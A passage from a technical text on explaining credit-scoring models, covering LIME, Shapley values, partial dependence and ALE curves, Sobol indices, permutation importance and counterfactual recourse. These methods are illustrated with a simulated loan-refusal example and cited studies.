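Even a correctly calculated contribution to the score can overstate how much information an input adds about the borrower. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, card use lowered the average refused applicant's score by 0.42. Once the rest of the file was known, card use added only 0.19 to the true log odds of default, because late payments and other entries carried much of the same information.

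### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, doesn't divide a gap. It fits a simple model to the complex one in the area around a single case:

1. Create many variations of the case by changing its inputs.
2. Run the complex model on each variation.
3. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the original case.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results.
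5. Report its coefficients as the explanation.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the error of g compared with the complex model f, with each variation weighted by the closeness function π, and Ω is a penalty for the complexity of g.

The user has to decide what counts as close. The table shows the coefficients of a linear fit to the loan formula for three neighbourhoods, with the variations spread evenly and weighted equally.

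| Neighbourhood | Per percentage point of debt share | Per year of history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt share within 3 points of the applicant's, history within less than a year | −3.0 | +10.0 |
| Debt share within 10 points, history within 2 years | −4.7 | +18.4 |
| The whole population | −3.3 | +11.3 |

In the smallest neighbourhood everyone gets the joint deduction, so it doesn't affect the slopes and the explanation leaves it out. The middle neighbourhood spreads the deduction over the nearby range, so a year of history seems to be worth 18 points, although the applicant's next year is worth 50 and the year after that 10.

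Nair and colleagues argue that LIME also won't work for refusals if the applicant and the approved reference are far apart and a straight line fits poorly between them. The slopes from the smallest neighbourhood predict a gap of 135 points between our applicant and the middle person, which is 40 points less than the actual gap.

Lundberg and Lee found that one particular set of weights makes the regression's coefficients equal to the Shapley values, provided the regression records only whether each input has the applicant's value or the reference value. They call this version Kernel SHAP. Its weights depend on how many inputs have the applicant's values. With ten inputs, a combination with one applicant value gets 70 times the weight of a combination with five. LIME's weights are usually chosen by rule of thumb, so its coefficients may not add up to the gap.

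In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested several methods on artificial data where a known formula gives each input's true influence. The figures are rank correlations with the true order of influence, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Non-linear with few relevant inputs | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Interactions | 0.23 | 0.47 |

LIME did well where a single straight line fits throughout and badly otherwise. Neither result on interactions is good enough for naming reasons with confidence. But the comparison isn't neutral. Katakam defines true influence through slopes, which favours gradient methods such as the one the paper proposes, and the networks may have used some inputs that the true formula doesn't contain.

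### Are Shapley values explanations at all?

Kumar and colleagues doubt that dividing a gap fairly among the inputs tells people what they want to know. Our applicant's debt share has a value of −65 compared with the middle person, but lowering it to 30 would add 85 points. The figures differ because −65 is an average of the effects of changing debt share for several hypothetical people, most of whom are not the applicant.

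The sign of a value can mislead too. In one of their examples, the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and a person has x = 1. The average score is 0, so x gets a value of +2. The person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score, but the score is already at its maximum.

They also question the linearity axiom. If a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the result, whatever its value. That seems defensible to me only as a description of joint effects, since no single input changes the average by itself. The equal shares don't show which input was unusual.

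Where inputs work mainly through their combinations, a lender does better to report the combination itself.

Huang and Marques-Silva make a more radical objection. They call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one set of inputs that guarantees the decision and from which nothing can be dropped. They found models in which irrelevant inputs get large Shapley values and relevant ones get zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a tiny example with two inputs, A and B:

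| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of B. Yet for the case A = 1, B = 1, measured against the average output of 0.75, A gets a Shapley value of 0 and B gets 0.25. A's value is 0 because its contributions cancel out, with +0.5 compared with the top left cell and −0.5 compared with the top right cell. Reporting those comparisons separately would have revealed A's role.

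The same conflict occurs in our loan refusal. In this population, someone with an income of 30 and a debt share of 45 can score at most 585, and only with ten years of history. Income and debt share together guarantee the refusal, so history is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. Yet history has a Shapley value of −50, and it accounts for the largest loss when the applicant is compared with the person who scores 603.

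One objection is that the two approaches measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges this objection, but answers that advocates of Shapley values had promised a value of zero for any input with no influence on a prediction. The objection seems right for the loan, because history did cost the applicant points and a notice about the factors scored can properly include it. But an applicant who reads "length of credit history" as the main reason may wrongly think that waiting would be enough. Relevance also depends on the range of values chosen for consideration. With 12 years of history, the applicant would score 605 and pass.

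The critics now attribute the problem to the usual value function rather than to Shapley's rule itself (*The Explanation Game*, 2025). Létoffé and colleagues build corrected scores on a value function that accounts for which inputs guarantee the prediction. If v(S) were 1 when the inputs in S guarantee the refusal and 0 otherwise, income and debt share would each score 1/2 and history would score 0. These scores describe the decision well, but they no longer show how many points the applicant lost for each input.

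### Drawing the result as a waterfall chart

A waterfall chart shows how the contributions lead from the baseline to the result. Lundberg and Lee illustrate SHAP with a diagram of this kind. In our applicant's chart, the horizontal axis shows the score, and the bars start at 640, the middle person's score. The top bar, for debt share, runs left from 640 to 575. The income bar runs from 575 to 515, and the history bar from 515 to 465. Each bar is labeled with the input's name, the applicant's value and the points, such as "Debt share 45%: −65".

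Readers could easily misunderstand a vertical line at the pass mark of 600. The debt bar would cross it, which would suggest that debt share alone caused the refusal. If history came first, its bar would run from 640 to 590 and cross the line instead. The ends of the bars also aren't scores that anyone would get. The middle person with a debt share of 45 would score 595, not 575.

A more informative version has a separate bar for the interaction: income −60, debt share −45, history −30, and debt share and history together −40. The extra bar shows that the combination of a high debt share and a short history had a further negative effect. The chart should also describe the baseline in words, such as "compared with someone who earns €45,000, spends 30% of it on debts and has five years of credit history". Without that description, readers can't interpret the −60 for income.

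### From attributions to stated reasons

A refusal notice has to be in words, so the lender must turn the numbers into a short list. Nair and colleagues developed a procedure in which the lender combines related inputs into factors, calculates the Shapley value of each factor against an approved reference, and lists the factors with the largest values. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

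Combining inputs can change the list. Nair and colleagues tested the method on a neural network with ten inputs and 50,000 simulated customers. For one refused applicant, the separate inputs contributed these shares of the gap:

| Input | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days late | 31% |
| Amount overdue | 29% |
| Age of credit | 27% |
| Accounts 60 days late | 17% |

A notice with two reasons would have mentioned late payment twice and left out the age of the applicant's credit. With the three measures of lateness combined, late payment accounts for 76% and age of credit for 30%, so both appear. (The shares exceed 100% because the applicant's balances counted in their favour.)

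The lender has to calculate a factor's value directly, by changing all its inputs at once. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that adding up the inputs' separate values generally gives a different number. Changing related inputs together also avoids some impossible combinations, such as a balance higher than the credit limit allows.

A factor can be too broad to be a specific reason. If "card use" combines the balance, the limit and the share of the limit in use, its value doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. The lender then has to look at the applicant's figures and the reference figures to choose how to word the reason.

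A reason can describe the model accurately and still sound absurd. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the applicant with the serious late payment had an account more than 24 years old, yet the age of the file counted against them by 0.40 compared with the random group. The simulation deliberately treats young files as less risky when card use is high. A real lender that found such a result should check the model before sending the letter. Nair and colleagues would prevent such results with monotonic constraints. They also want scores to change smoothly, because nobody can justify a large difference in score between two nearly identical applicants. The loan formula's joint deduction does not meet this second requirement.

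Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting them. With each decision, a lender would need to store at least the reference cases, the method's version, the grouping of inputs and the number of draws. Otherwise an auditor who recalculates the reasons may get a different list and be unable to tell why.

Before the letter goes out, we should check the facts behind the inputs. The applicant and the middle person both spend €13,500 a year on debts, yet the applicant's largest loss compared with the middle person is for debt share, which suggests that the applicant owes too much. The Shapley values for the underlying facts are −125 for income, −50 for history and 0 for debt payments. The letter can still give "debt share" as a reason, because the formula scores it, but it should add that the share is high because €13,500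 is a large part of the applicant's income.

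## Charting how the output changes across an input's range and a population

A validator who has to approve the loan model needs a global explanation, which can be a curve for each input showing how the output changes across that input's range, or a ranking of all the inputs by their influence.

| Chart or measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Tornado chart | How far does one case's score move as each input alone goes from low to high? |
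| Partial dependence | What would the average score be if everyone had this value? |
| Individual curves | What would each person score at this value? |
| Accumulated local effects | How does a small change affect the people who are already near this value? |
| Permutation importance | How much worse does the model predict after we shuffle this input? |
| Beeswarm plot | How do this input's attributions vary from person to person? |
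| Sobol indices | How much of the variation in scores comes from this input? |

### Sweeping one input at a time

In a one-at-a-time sweep, the analyst chooses a reference case, moves one input through its range and leaves the others alone. A tornado chart draws each sweep as a horizontal bar from the lowest score to the highest, with the widest bar on top. These are the bars for two reference cases:

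| Input | Middle of the population | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 540 to 740 | 425 to 625 |
| Debt share | 580 to 700 | 450 to 610 |
| History | 590 to 690 | 445 to 585 |

The sweeps from the middle person don't show the joint deduction, because none of them combines a high debt share with a short history. In the sweeps from the refused applicant, the bars for debt share and history are each 40 points wider. An analyst who charts only one reference case can therefore overlook an interaction.

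A bar's width also depends on where the sweep ends. If one customer earned €500,000, a sweep up to that income would make the bar 1,920 points wide. Sweeping between the 5th and 95th percentiles avoids this.

### Averages and individual curves

A partial dependence curve repeats the sweep for everyone and averages the results. For input j at the value x, the formula is:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, the other inputs of person i)

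Here f is the model, and the sum runs over all n people in the data. To get the curve's height at a debt share of 20, we give everyone a debt share of 20, leave their incomes and histories as they are, and average the scores. We repeat this for a grid of values to get the whole curve.

In the loan population, the curve for debt share starts at 700 at 10% and falls 3 points per percentage point, to 610 at 40%. There it steps down by 12 points, then continues at the same slope to 568 at 50%. The step is 12 points because the 40-point deduction applies only to the 30% of people with short histories.

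We can draw each person's sweep separately, as an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. At 40%, the curves of people with short histories drop by 40 points and the others don't drop at all, so nobody loses the 12 points shown by the average.

The average can also mislead readers about which debt shares ensure approval. It stays above the pass mark of 600 up to a debt share of 40%, but the lender would still refuse 45% of applicants if they all had that debt share. The refused applicant's own curve reaches 600 only at a debt share of 13.3%.

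Averaging can even cancel out an effect. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 cases. Raising one input lowered the outcome in half of them and raised it equally in the rest. When they trained boosted trees on the data, the partial dependence curve was almost flat, as if the input hardly mattered, while the curves for individual cases clearly sloped up or down.

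A similar pattern appears in the Boston housing data, which covers 506 neighbourhoods and their median home values. On average, the age of the homes barely affected the prediction. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predicted values rose with age where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few.

Individual curves can be hard to compare when they start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues shift them to start at zero. In the loan example, every shifted curve reaches −90 at a debt share of 40%. By 50%, the curves are at −120 for people with long histories and −160 for people with short ones. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve. If an input has no interactions, all the slope curves coincide, so any spread among them shows where to look for an interaction.

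When there are thousands of people, the validator can plot a random sample of curves or split the population into groups. Two partial dependence curves, one for histories under three years and one for the rest, would describe the debt rule exactly. *GRANITE* (2026) automates the splitting by searching for splits that leave as little interaction as possible within the resulting regions.

### Curves for inputs that move together

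Partial dependence assigns everyone the same debt share, even if no one like them could have it. Apley (2016) illustrates the problem in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, using a regression tree trained on 200 generated cases in which two inputs were almost equal. Drawing the curve for the first input required combining low values of it with high values of the second. The tree had no training data for such combinations, and its predictions for them pulled the curve far from the true effect.

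Another method averages the scores of only those people who really have a debt share near 20%, then those near 25%, and so on. If people with high debt shares also tend to have low incomes, the resulting curve will mix the effects of both.

Apley's solution, *accumulated local effects* (ALE), uses real neighbours but averages differences instead of scores:

1. Divide the input's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of people in each.
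2. For each person in an interval, calculate the score at its upper edge and at its lower edge, keeping the person's other inputs.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the curve so that its average over the population is zero.

The formula is:

ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σ [f(zₖ, others of person i) − f(zₖ₋₁, others of person i)] − constant

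The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing x. The inner sum runs over the nₖ people in interval k, whose edges are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. Each difference compares a person with themselves, so the effects of their other inputs aren't mixed in.

We divide debt share into intervals 5 percentage points wide. In most of them, everyone loses 15 points. Between 40% and 45%, people with long histories lose 15 points and those with short histories lose 55, for an average loss of 27. The ALE curve has the same shape as the partial dependence curve because the inputs in our population are independent.

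Suppose 30% of the lender's customers still have short histories, but none of these short-history customers has a debt share above 40%. The partial dependence curve keeps its 12-point step, because its calculation assigns them high debt shares anyway. The ALE curve has no step, because everyone in the interval from 40% to 45% has a long history.

ALE describes the existing customers better here, but its curve does not show a rule that is in the formula. If the lender starts to attract people with short histories and high debts, the ALE curve will not have shown how the formula treats them. A validator who finds that the two curves differ should check which combinations of inputs the data contain before choosing one.

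ALE also needs fewer model runs than partial dependence, which takes 25 times as many for one curve on a 50-point grid. But ALE curves are hard to interpret when the inputs are correlated and interact strongly, because it isn't clear what the separate effect of one input means. Apley advises against reading single-input curves in isolation in that case.

### Ranking inputs by shuffling or by attributions

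Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees. The analyst measures the model's prediction error, shuffles one input so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures the error again. The increase in error is the input's importance.

The loan example has no repayment data, so we can instead measure how much shuffling changes the scores. Shuffling income typically moves a score by 82 points, debt share by 56 and history by 47. (These are root mean squares, which give large changes more weight.)

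*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) proposed another approach, which combines explanations of single decisions into one chart. A *beeswarm plot* has a row for each input, and each row has one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position shows the input's Shapley value for that person, and its colour shows whether the input's value is high or low. Dots that would overlap are stacked.

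For the loan model, the income row runs from −100 to +100, with low incomes on the left. The debt row runs from about −80 to +67. On that row, a person with a debt share of 45% is at −64.5 with a short history and −49.5 with a long one. Dots of one colour that spread out like this are a sign of an interaction, though the plot doesn't show which other input is involved. Colouring the debt row by history would show the interaction between the two.

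The rows are often sorted by the average absolute Shapley value, which is 50 for income, 33 for debt share and 28 for history. Averaging the signed values would be useless because each input's positive and negative values cancel out, as Zhu and Apley point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

### Dividing up the variation in scores

Engineers had a similar problem with simulations of physical systems. They wanted to know which uncertain inputs caused most of the uncertainty in the result, and developed *variance-based sensitivity analysis* to find out. Its main measures are the Sobol indices:

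First-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

Total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

To compute the first-order index of income, we fix income at one value, average the scores over all other inputs, and repeat for every income value. The variance of these averages is 3,333 and the variance of all scores is 5,958, so income's first-order index is 3,333 / 5,958 = 0.56. For the total index, we fix every input except income and measure how much variance remains on average, so the total index includes every interaction that involves income.

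| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Debt share | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| History | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Debt share and history together | 0.01 | |

The totals add up to slightly more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both debt share and history. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that permutation importance equals the total index multiplied by 2Var(f) if the model predicts perfectly and the error measure is squared error.

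The joint deduction turns an approval into a refusal for about a fifth of the people it applies to, even though its interaction share is only 0.01. The share is so small partly because the deduction affects few people and partly because the first-order indices absorb much of its effect. A validator looking for harm to individuals shouldn't dismiss an interaction because its share of the variance is small.

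The global ranking also differs from the reasons for our applicant's refusal. Income explains more than half of the variation in scores, but compared with the average score of 637, the applicant lost 64.5 points for debt share and 60 for income. The applicant's income is €15,000 below average, which isn't extreme in a population where some people are €25,000 below. A lender that copied the global ranking into every refusal letter would give this applicant the wrong main reason.

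The shares depend on the population as well as the formula. If everyone earned between €40,000 and €50,000, income's share would fall from 56% to 5%, although each extra €1,000 would still add 4 points. A report of Sobol indices should therefore state which population it used.

Accurate estimates may take 10,000 or more model runs, according to *Sobol' Matrices For Multi-Output Models With Quantified Uncertainty* (2025). A validator who can't run a vendor's model at all may have only records of past cases and their outputs. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, fits a substitute model to such records and estimates first-order indices from it. These estimates depend on how well the substitute matches the vendor's model.

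### Screening with the Morris method

*Morris screening* finds the inputs that deserve closer study with relatively little computation. It starts from a random case and changes each input once by a fixed step, keeping each change before making the next. It then repeats this from other random cases.

In this example, each step is half of an input's range. One path starts from an income of 30, a debt share of 25 and a history of 1 year, which scores 555. Raising income to 55 adds 100 points, raising debt share to 45 subtracts 100, and raising history to 6 years adds 90. A second path starts from an income of 30, a debt share of 15 and a history of 4 years. On this path, the income step adds 100 points, the debt share step subtracts 60, and the history step adds 50.

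In Morris screening, the analyst reports the average size of the output changes each input causes and how much those changes vary. Income has a large, constant effect. The effects of debt share and history vary, so each must either interact with another input or have a curved effect, but the screening doesn't show which.

With k inputs, each path takes k + 1 runs, so ten paths for the fraud detector's 87 inputs would take 880 runs. Small steps can miss effects. A step of 2 percentage points in debt share would rarely cross the threshold at 40 and would usually miss the joint deduction. Zhu and Apley consider measures of this kind problematic for machine learning models, so it seems best to use Morris screening only to choose inputs for further analysis.

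### How correlated inputs distort rankings

Shuffling one input's values across people can create impossible combinations. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

A test of the consequences used simulated data with ten inputs of known weight. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of those had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression gave the right order because it extends straight lines beyond the data, which happened to be correct here, while the flexible models' predictions there were unreliable.

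The errors can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with interactions to the Boston housing data and explained 92% of the variance in home values. Shuffling made the share of land zoned for large plots appear to be the most important input, with a score of about 220. The score fell to 0.72 when they restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations. SHAP had the same problem. It attributed $448,000 to property tax in a neighbourhood with a predicted home value of $6,000, because the artificial cases used in the calculation included home values as low as minus $1 million. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

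To restrict the shuffling, Borgonovo and colleagues predict each input from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. They first convert the values to a normal distribution and later convert them back, so that no shuffled value falls outside the observed range.

Restricted shuffling, however, measures only the information that an input adds to the others. In a linear model where two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, each keeps only 19% of the importance it would have if they were independent. If a lender recorded both annual and monthly income, the restricted importance of each would be zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignores income.

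Hooker and Mentch recommend restricted shuffling, or retraining the model without the input. Zhu and Apley consider underestimating an input's importance as serious as relying on impossible cases, and propose ALE-based rankings that are meant to avoid both problems. Restricted shuffling suits a validator who wants to know whether the lender could stop collecting an input, while ALE-based measures are better for learning which inputs the model uses. Obvious duplicates, such as annual and monthly income, can be shuffled together so that they count as one factor.

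Quick checks can also indicate whether correlation between inputs is a problem. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* adds up the partial dependence curves to predict the model's output, then uses a regression to rescale each curve. If the inputs are independent, rescaling can't improve the prediction, so an improvement is a warning that they are dependent, but the check doesn't measure how strongly. *TRIP* (2025) provides a statistical test for importance scores that shuffling has inflated.

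When inputs are dependent, Sobol indices no longer represent percentages of the variance, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains. *Shapley effects* apply Shapley's averaging to the variance and restore shares that add up to 100%. Zhu and Apley object that such shares can hide an influential input. If a model adds two inputs with equal weights and the inputs almost always move in opposite directions, their effects cancel and both get a value near zero, but the output will still change if one of them later changes alone.

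### Showing how uncertain a curve is

Software usually draws a curve as the same solid line throughout, whether a given part is based on thousands of people or three. The simplest fix is to mark the data along the axis and end the curve where the data end, so the income curve for our population should stop at €70,000. Goldstein and colleagues add tick marks that divide the cases into tenths, which shows readers where cases are sparse.

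An uncertainty band can represent different kinds of uncertainty. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes error due to the trained model from error due to calculating its curve with limited data. ALE curves are especially sensitive to small samples because each interval contains only some of the cases.

They also studied whether to draw curves from the training data or from held-out test cases. Using the training data added no noticeable bias in their simulations. With 1,250 cases and an overfitted model, ALE curves from the held-out fifth had more than five times the variance of those from the training data. Averaging curves from several models, with each curve drawn from cases left out of that model's training, also worked well.

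To show how much the curve depends on the particular training data, an analyst can retrain the model on different samples of past cases. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, calculate the variance of the average curve at each point as:

(1/k + c) × s²

Here k is the number of retrained models, s² is the variance among their curves, and c is the size of the test set divided by that of the training set. The term c corrects for overlap between the samples, which makes the curves vary less than they would if each model had fresh data.

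Suppose a lender trains 15 models, each on 80% of its cases, and the values of their curves at a debt share of 45% have a standard deviation of 8 points. The 95% band extends about 4 points either side without the correction and about 10 points with it. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package, applies the same correction to permutation importance.

Missing data add further uncertainty. Golchian and Wright removed 40% of the values from a dataset on wine quality and filled each gap with the average. The model's squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, the strongest input, fell sharply. A lender that fills in missing incomes this way could underestimate the importance of income. Filling the gaps several times with different plausible values and combining the results gave more trustworthy uncertainty bands in most of their tests.

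Different types of model can have different partial dependence curves even when they predict about equally well. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) trained up to 22 models on each of 35 datasets and kept those whose error was within 5% of the best. They averaged the partial dependence curves of these models and drew a band around the average. In 15 of the 29 datasets with more than one such model, less than 70% of the best model's curve was inside the band.

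That figure probably overstates the disagreement, because a band around an average gets narrower as the number of models grows, even if the models differ just as much. Drawing all the curves would show the disagreement more directly.

These bands matter when a validator wants to draw conclusions about borrowers in general, but they don't make an individual applicant's refusal uncertain. The bands from retraining show how the curve might have looked with other data, whereas the lender used one model, and its output for the applicant is a fact. Bands can also be too narrow where there are no data. For example, decision trees' predictions stay flat beyond the last case, so retrained trees may agree closely there even with no data to support them.

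### Reading importance as cause

Even a precise curve describes how the model behaves, not how the world works. In Zhu and Apley's example, a model that predicts scurvy from how much citrus sailors consume would rank citrus as important, and someone might conclude that any citrus juice prevents the disease. But boiled juice didn't prevent it, because boiling destroys vitamin C, which the model didn't include. Correcting that conclusion required measuring vitamin C, and a better ranking method wouldn't have helped.

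The loan model's income curve can be misread in the same way. It rises by 4 points per €1,000, but this doesn't show that a pay rise makes people more likely to repay. People with higher incomes may also have safer jobs or more savings, and the model may be using income as a sign of those. To learn how a pay rise affects repayment, the lender would need an experiment or data on the other possible causes.

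The curve can't predict how a pay rise would change the score, because it holds debt share fixed. If the refused applicant earned €10,000 more and paid the same amount on debts, their debt share would fall and the score would rise by about 114 points, not the 40 shown on the curve. To predict this change correctly, the lender has to recalculate debt share before running the model again.

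## Telling a person what would have changed the decision

The refused applicant scored 465 and needed 600. Many changes to the inputs would have added the missing 135 points, and the lender must choose which of these counterfactuals to put in the letter.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by optimisation. The search starts from the applicant's inputs x and looks for new inputs x′ that produce the desired output y′ while staying as close to x as possible:

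minimise over x′: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and d measures distance. The first part of the formula penalises any gap between the model's output and the target, and the search raises λ until that gap is small enough. The model's weights stay fixed. Each run begins at a random point, so repeated runs can produce different counterfactuals.

For the distance, they add up the changes in all inputs after scaling each one:

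d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k. Half of all people are within this distance of the median. In our population it is €12,500 for income, 10 percentage points for debt share and 2.5 years for history. These are some of the changes that would have led to approval:

| Change | Income (€) | Debt share | History (years) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
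| Income alone | 63,750 | 45% | 2 | 2.7 |
| Debt share alone | 30,000 | 13.3% | 2 | 3.2 |
| History alone | 30,000 | 45% | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Income and debt share | 50,000 | 40% | 2 | 2.1 |
| Income and history | 51,250 | 45% | 3 | 2.1 |

The last two rows tie for the smallest distance because both avoid the joint deduction. Lowering debt share from 45% to 40%, a distance of 0.5, adds 55 points, while raising income by the same distance adds only 25.

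Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how the inputs are scaled. Without scaling, a year of history would count as much as €1,000 of income, and the nearest counterfactual would be 11.5 years of history. If the incomes of the lender's customers were spread over half as wide a range, the nearest would be a debt share of 13.3%. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. It reflects how much customers differ from one another, which may have little to do with how hard it is for anyone to change.

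### Ruling out impossible changes

A search without constraints can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1 and left the distance unscaled, one student's earlier grade average would have had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4. With the scaled distance, the search changed only the exam score and, for some students, race.

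A search that minimises the sum of absolute changes tends to change only a few inputs, which makes the letter easier to read. Minimising the sum of squared changes tends to produce many small changes instead. The search can also keep every input within the range of past cases. In our population nobody has more than 10 years of history, so this constraint removes the "history alone" row.

Advice to an applicant should never include a change of race, but an auditor may want to see one. For some Black students, the law school search changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. A search that holds race fixed can't reveal this, and Barocas and colleagues warn that applicants might then believe that the decision depended only on things they could control. A lender could run the search twice, holding race fixed for letters to applicants and letting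 it change for audits. Even when the search is free to change race, a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant.

### Choosing which answer to give

The closest counterfactual may not be the easiest to reach. To reach a debt share of 13.3% on the same income, our applicant would have to cut debt payments from €13,500 a year to €4,000. That might be easy for someone about to inherit money and impossible for someone else. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade the applicant's privacy.

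*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes selecting the inputs to include in an explanation by what people can act on. An input's score is the share of possible changes to that input alone that would reverse the decision. If every value in our population's range counts as possible, income scores 12.5%, debt share about 8% and history 0. The explanation would leave out history, although history's Shapley value was −50 compared with the middle applicant.

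A lender may benefit from telling the applicant about one target rather than another. Suppose it charges 12% interest to people who score 600 and 8% to those who score 650. With a debt share of 40%, the applicant would need an income of €50,000 for the expensive loan and €62,500 for the cheaper one. A letter that mentions only €50,000 is accurate, but it steers the applicant towards the loan that earns the lender more. Barocas and colleagues describe this risk and note that a borrower may not realise the advice applies to one particular rate. The lender should state the rate in the letter or let the applicant choose a target.

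### When one change causes another

The table treats the inputs as independent, but a higher income also lowers the debt share if debt payments stay at €13,500, so an income of about €43,400 is enough. The €63,750 counterfactual is correct under the formula, but it describes someone whose debt payments have also more than doubled, to about €28,700. An applicant would hardly take "if you earned more" to mean that.

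Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such connections, but argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and that treating inputs separately makes sense when people are checking their files for errors. This defence works for explaining a past decision, but advice about a future one has to account for what else will change.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) therefore searches for actions instead of new inputs. In its example, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and requires a total of at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000. An ordinary counterfactual would be a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also increases savings to $28,000, and the applicant qualifies.

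The problem becomes:

minimise over actions A: cost(A), provided that f(inputs after A and its consequences) reaches the pass mark

For our applicant, the calculation has three steps:

1. Use the current inputs to work out what is specific to this person, here debt payments of €13,500 a year.
2. Change what the person acts on, here income, to €43,400.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The debt share becomes 31.1% and the score 600.

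This also changes which inputs the search may alter. Karimi and colleagues distinguish inputs that can't change, such as race, from those that change only when something else does, such as a credit score. Our applicant can change debt share only through income or debt payments. History grows by itself, so in a year the joint deduction will no longer apply and the applicant will need an income of only about €41,800.

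One test compared a causal method with ordinary counterfactuals for 50 people whom a model trained on German credit data had classed as risky. The ordinary counterfactuals called for total changes that were on average 39% larger with logistic regression and 65% larger with a decision tree. They would have had one man wait six years, whereas the causal method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less. The totals are sums of scaled changes, so they don't measure the effort real people would make, and the causal relationships were estimated from the data.

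Such estimates are the main weakness of causal recourse. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations that connect the inputs, and proposes choosing actions that succeed with high probability instead. In the loan example, we know how to calculate debt share, but we don't know whether debt payments will stay the same. If the better-paid job requires a car with loan payments of €3,000 a year, the applicant will score about 580 on an income of €43,400 and fail again.

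### Whether the advice survives a new model

The nearest counterfactual puts the applicant exactly at the pass mark, so even a small change to the model can invalidate it. To test how often this happens, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals with eight methods. They then changed each network in eight ways, such as retraining it on resampled data or altering its architecture, and checked whether the counterfactuals still worked.

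Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid after 52% of the model changes on home-equity credit data, and after 68% on the dataset where they did best. But retraining on resampled data changed only about 5% of the networks' predictions on average. A lender could therefore see almost no difference between its old and new models, even though the new one refused many applicants who had followed the lender's advice.

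Some methods aim beyond the pass mark. RobX looks for counterfactuals around which the model's output is stable, and nearly all of them survived. But on the credit data, they required changes more than twice as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. APΔS tests each counterfactual against small random changes to the network's weights. On the credit data, 95% of its counterfactuals survived, and they required smaller changes than those from Wachter and colleagues' method. On breast cancer data, however, only 11% survived when the network was retrained from a different random starting point. A lender should test a method on the kind of model update it expects to make.

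Advice can be unstable even if the lender never retrains. *ElliCE* (2026) notes that a counterfactual for one model can fail under another in the same Rashomon set, a group of models with nearly equal accuracy. The lender's advice to an applicant may therefore depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of model.

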